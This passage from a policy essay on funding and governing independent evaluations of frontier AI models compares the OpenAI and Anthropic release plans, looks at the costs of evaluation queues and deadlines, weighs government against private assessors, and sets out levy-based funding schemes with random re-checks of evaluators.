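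In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticises the plan's deadline because the rule is weakest when the government is busiest. She accepts that there are good reasons not to let one government office decide what a company may publish, but a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of an automatic release.

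Three models came out on a single day in September 2026, so evaluators could face a queue. Suppose CAISSI has one team, each evaluation takes four weeks and the deadline is six weeks. If three models arrive together, the team finishes after four, eight and twelve weeks. Under OpenAI's rule, developers could release the second and third models before their evaluations were complete. They could even submit models at the same time on purpose.

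If the government extended the deadline until the team had finished, the second model would wait two extra weeks and the third six. At $100 million a week, the figure in the earlier example, the delay would cost the developers $800 million. Two more teams of 50 people would remove the queue and, at AISI's budget of roughly $800,000 per employee, would cost $80 million a year. The extension would give developers a strong reason to want a well-staffed evaluator, but they would have much less reason if they could release their models without waiting for the evaluator to finish.

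Khan also questions why OpenAI's plan relies on private assessors. The US government uses private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to set up than a new industry of certified assessors, and they could work more easily with secret information. Khan accepts that the number of assessments could grow as companies make more versions and use more models internally, and says a mix of government and private assessors would then be reasonable.

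Her argument is persuasive for tests of the few most dangerous models, but weaker for the wider system that Kalkar and colleagues want, in which evaluators would also check hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. No government team could visit all of them. Speed would also depend on hiring, which the American centre has found difficult. Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its current budget, but Congress hasn't passed it.

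Another problem is the order in which Congress acts. OpenAI's plan would override state laws on the same risks, and the Great American AI Act draft would override some of them. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests were ready, Illinois's audits could end with nothing to replace them.

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one modelled on aviation, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan calls this a sharply different answer from OpenAI's. Anthropic's plan would make the evaluator's skill even more important, because a mistaken result could keep a safe model off the market.

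### Making the industry pay together

A levy could pay for evaluations without letting any developer pay its own evaluator. Stein and colleagues recommend funding public bodies and outside auditors from a mixture of taxes and industry fees. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund for private evaluators, and a law would require AI companies to pay into it in advance. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would run the fund and assign the work. Companies and evaluators would have no say in running the fund.

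Proposals to fund AI evaluators through mandatory fees draw on other industries. Listed American companies must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of their auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Voluntary funds are less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

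A levy would also protect small developers. Suppose five companies have revenue of $20 billion each, a sixth has $20 million, and each needs a $5 million evaluation. If every company paid for its own, the smallest would spend a quarter of its revenue. If they shared the $30 million bill in proportion to revenue, each large company would pay about $6 million and the small one about $6,000. The large companies might object to paying for a competitor, but the extra $1 million each would be tiny compared with the cost of even one day's delay.

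Companies could still put pressure on the fund as a group, for example by lobbying for lower fees. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have a publicly accountable body approve the budget. They would also set aside money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Random re-checks were part of the system that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat.

Kalkar and colleagues say that the body that approves evaluators shouldn't also evaluate models, because it would have a conflict of interest. The two federal proposals come close to combining these roles. Under the Great American AI Act draft, for example, the federal centre would license private evaluators, and it already tests models. If the centre had passed a dangerous model, it might hesitate to punish a private evaluator for making the same mistake. But a licensing office with no testers would have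 to trust the evaluators' results. A government could avoid both problems by keeping its testers separate from the licensing office and having them repeat a random sample of the private evaluations.
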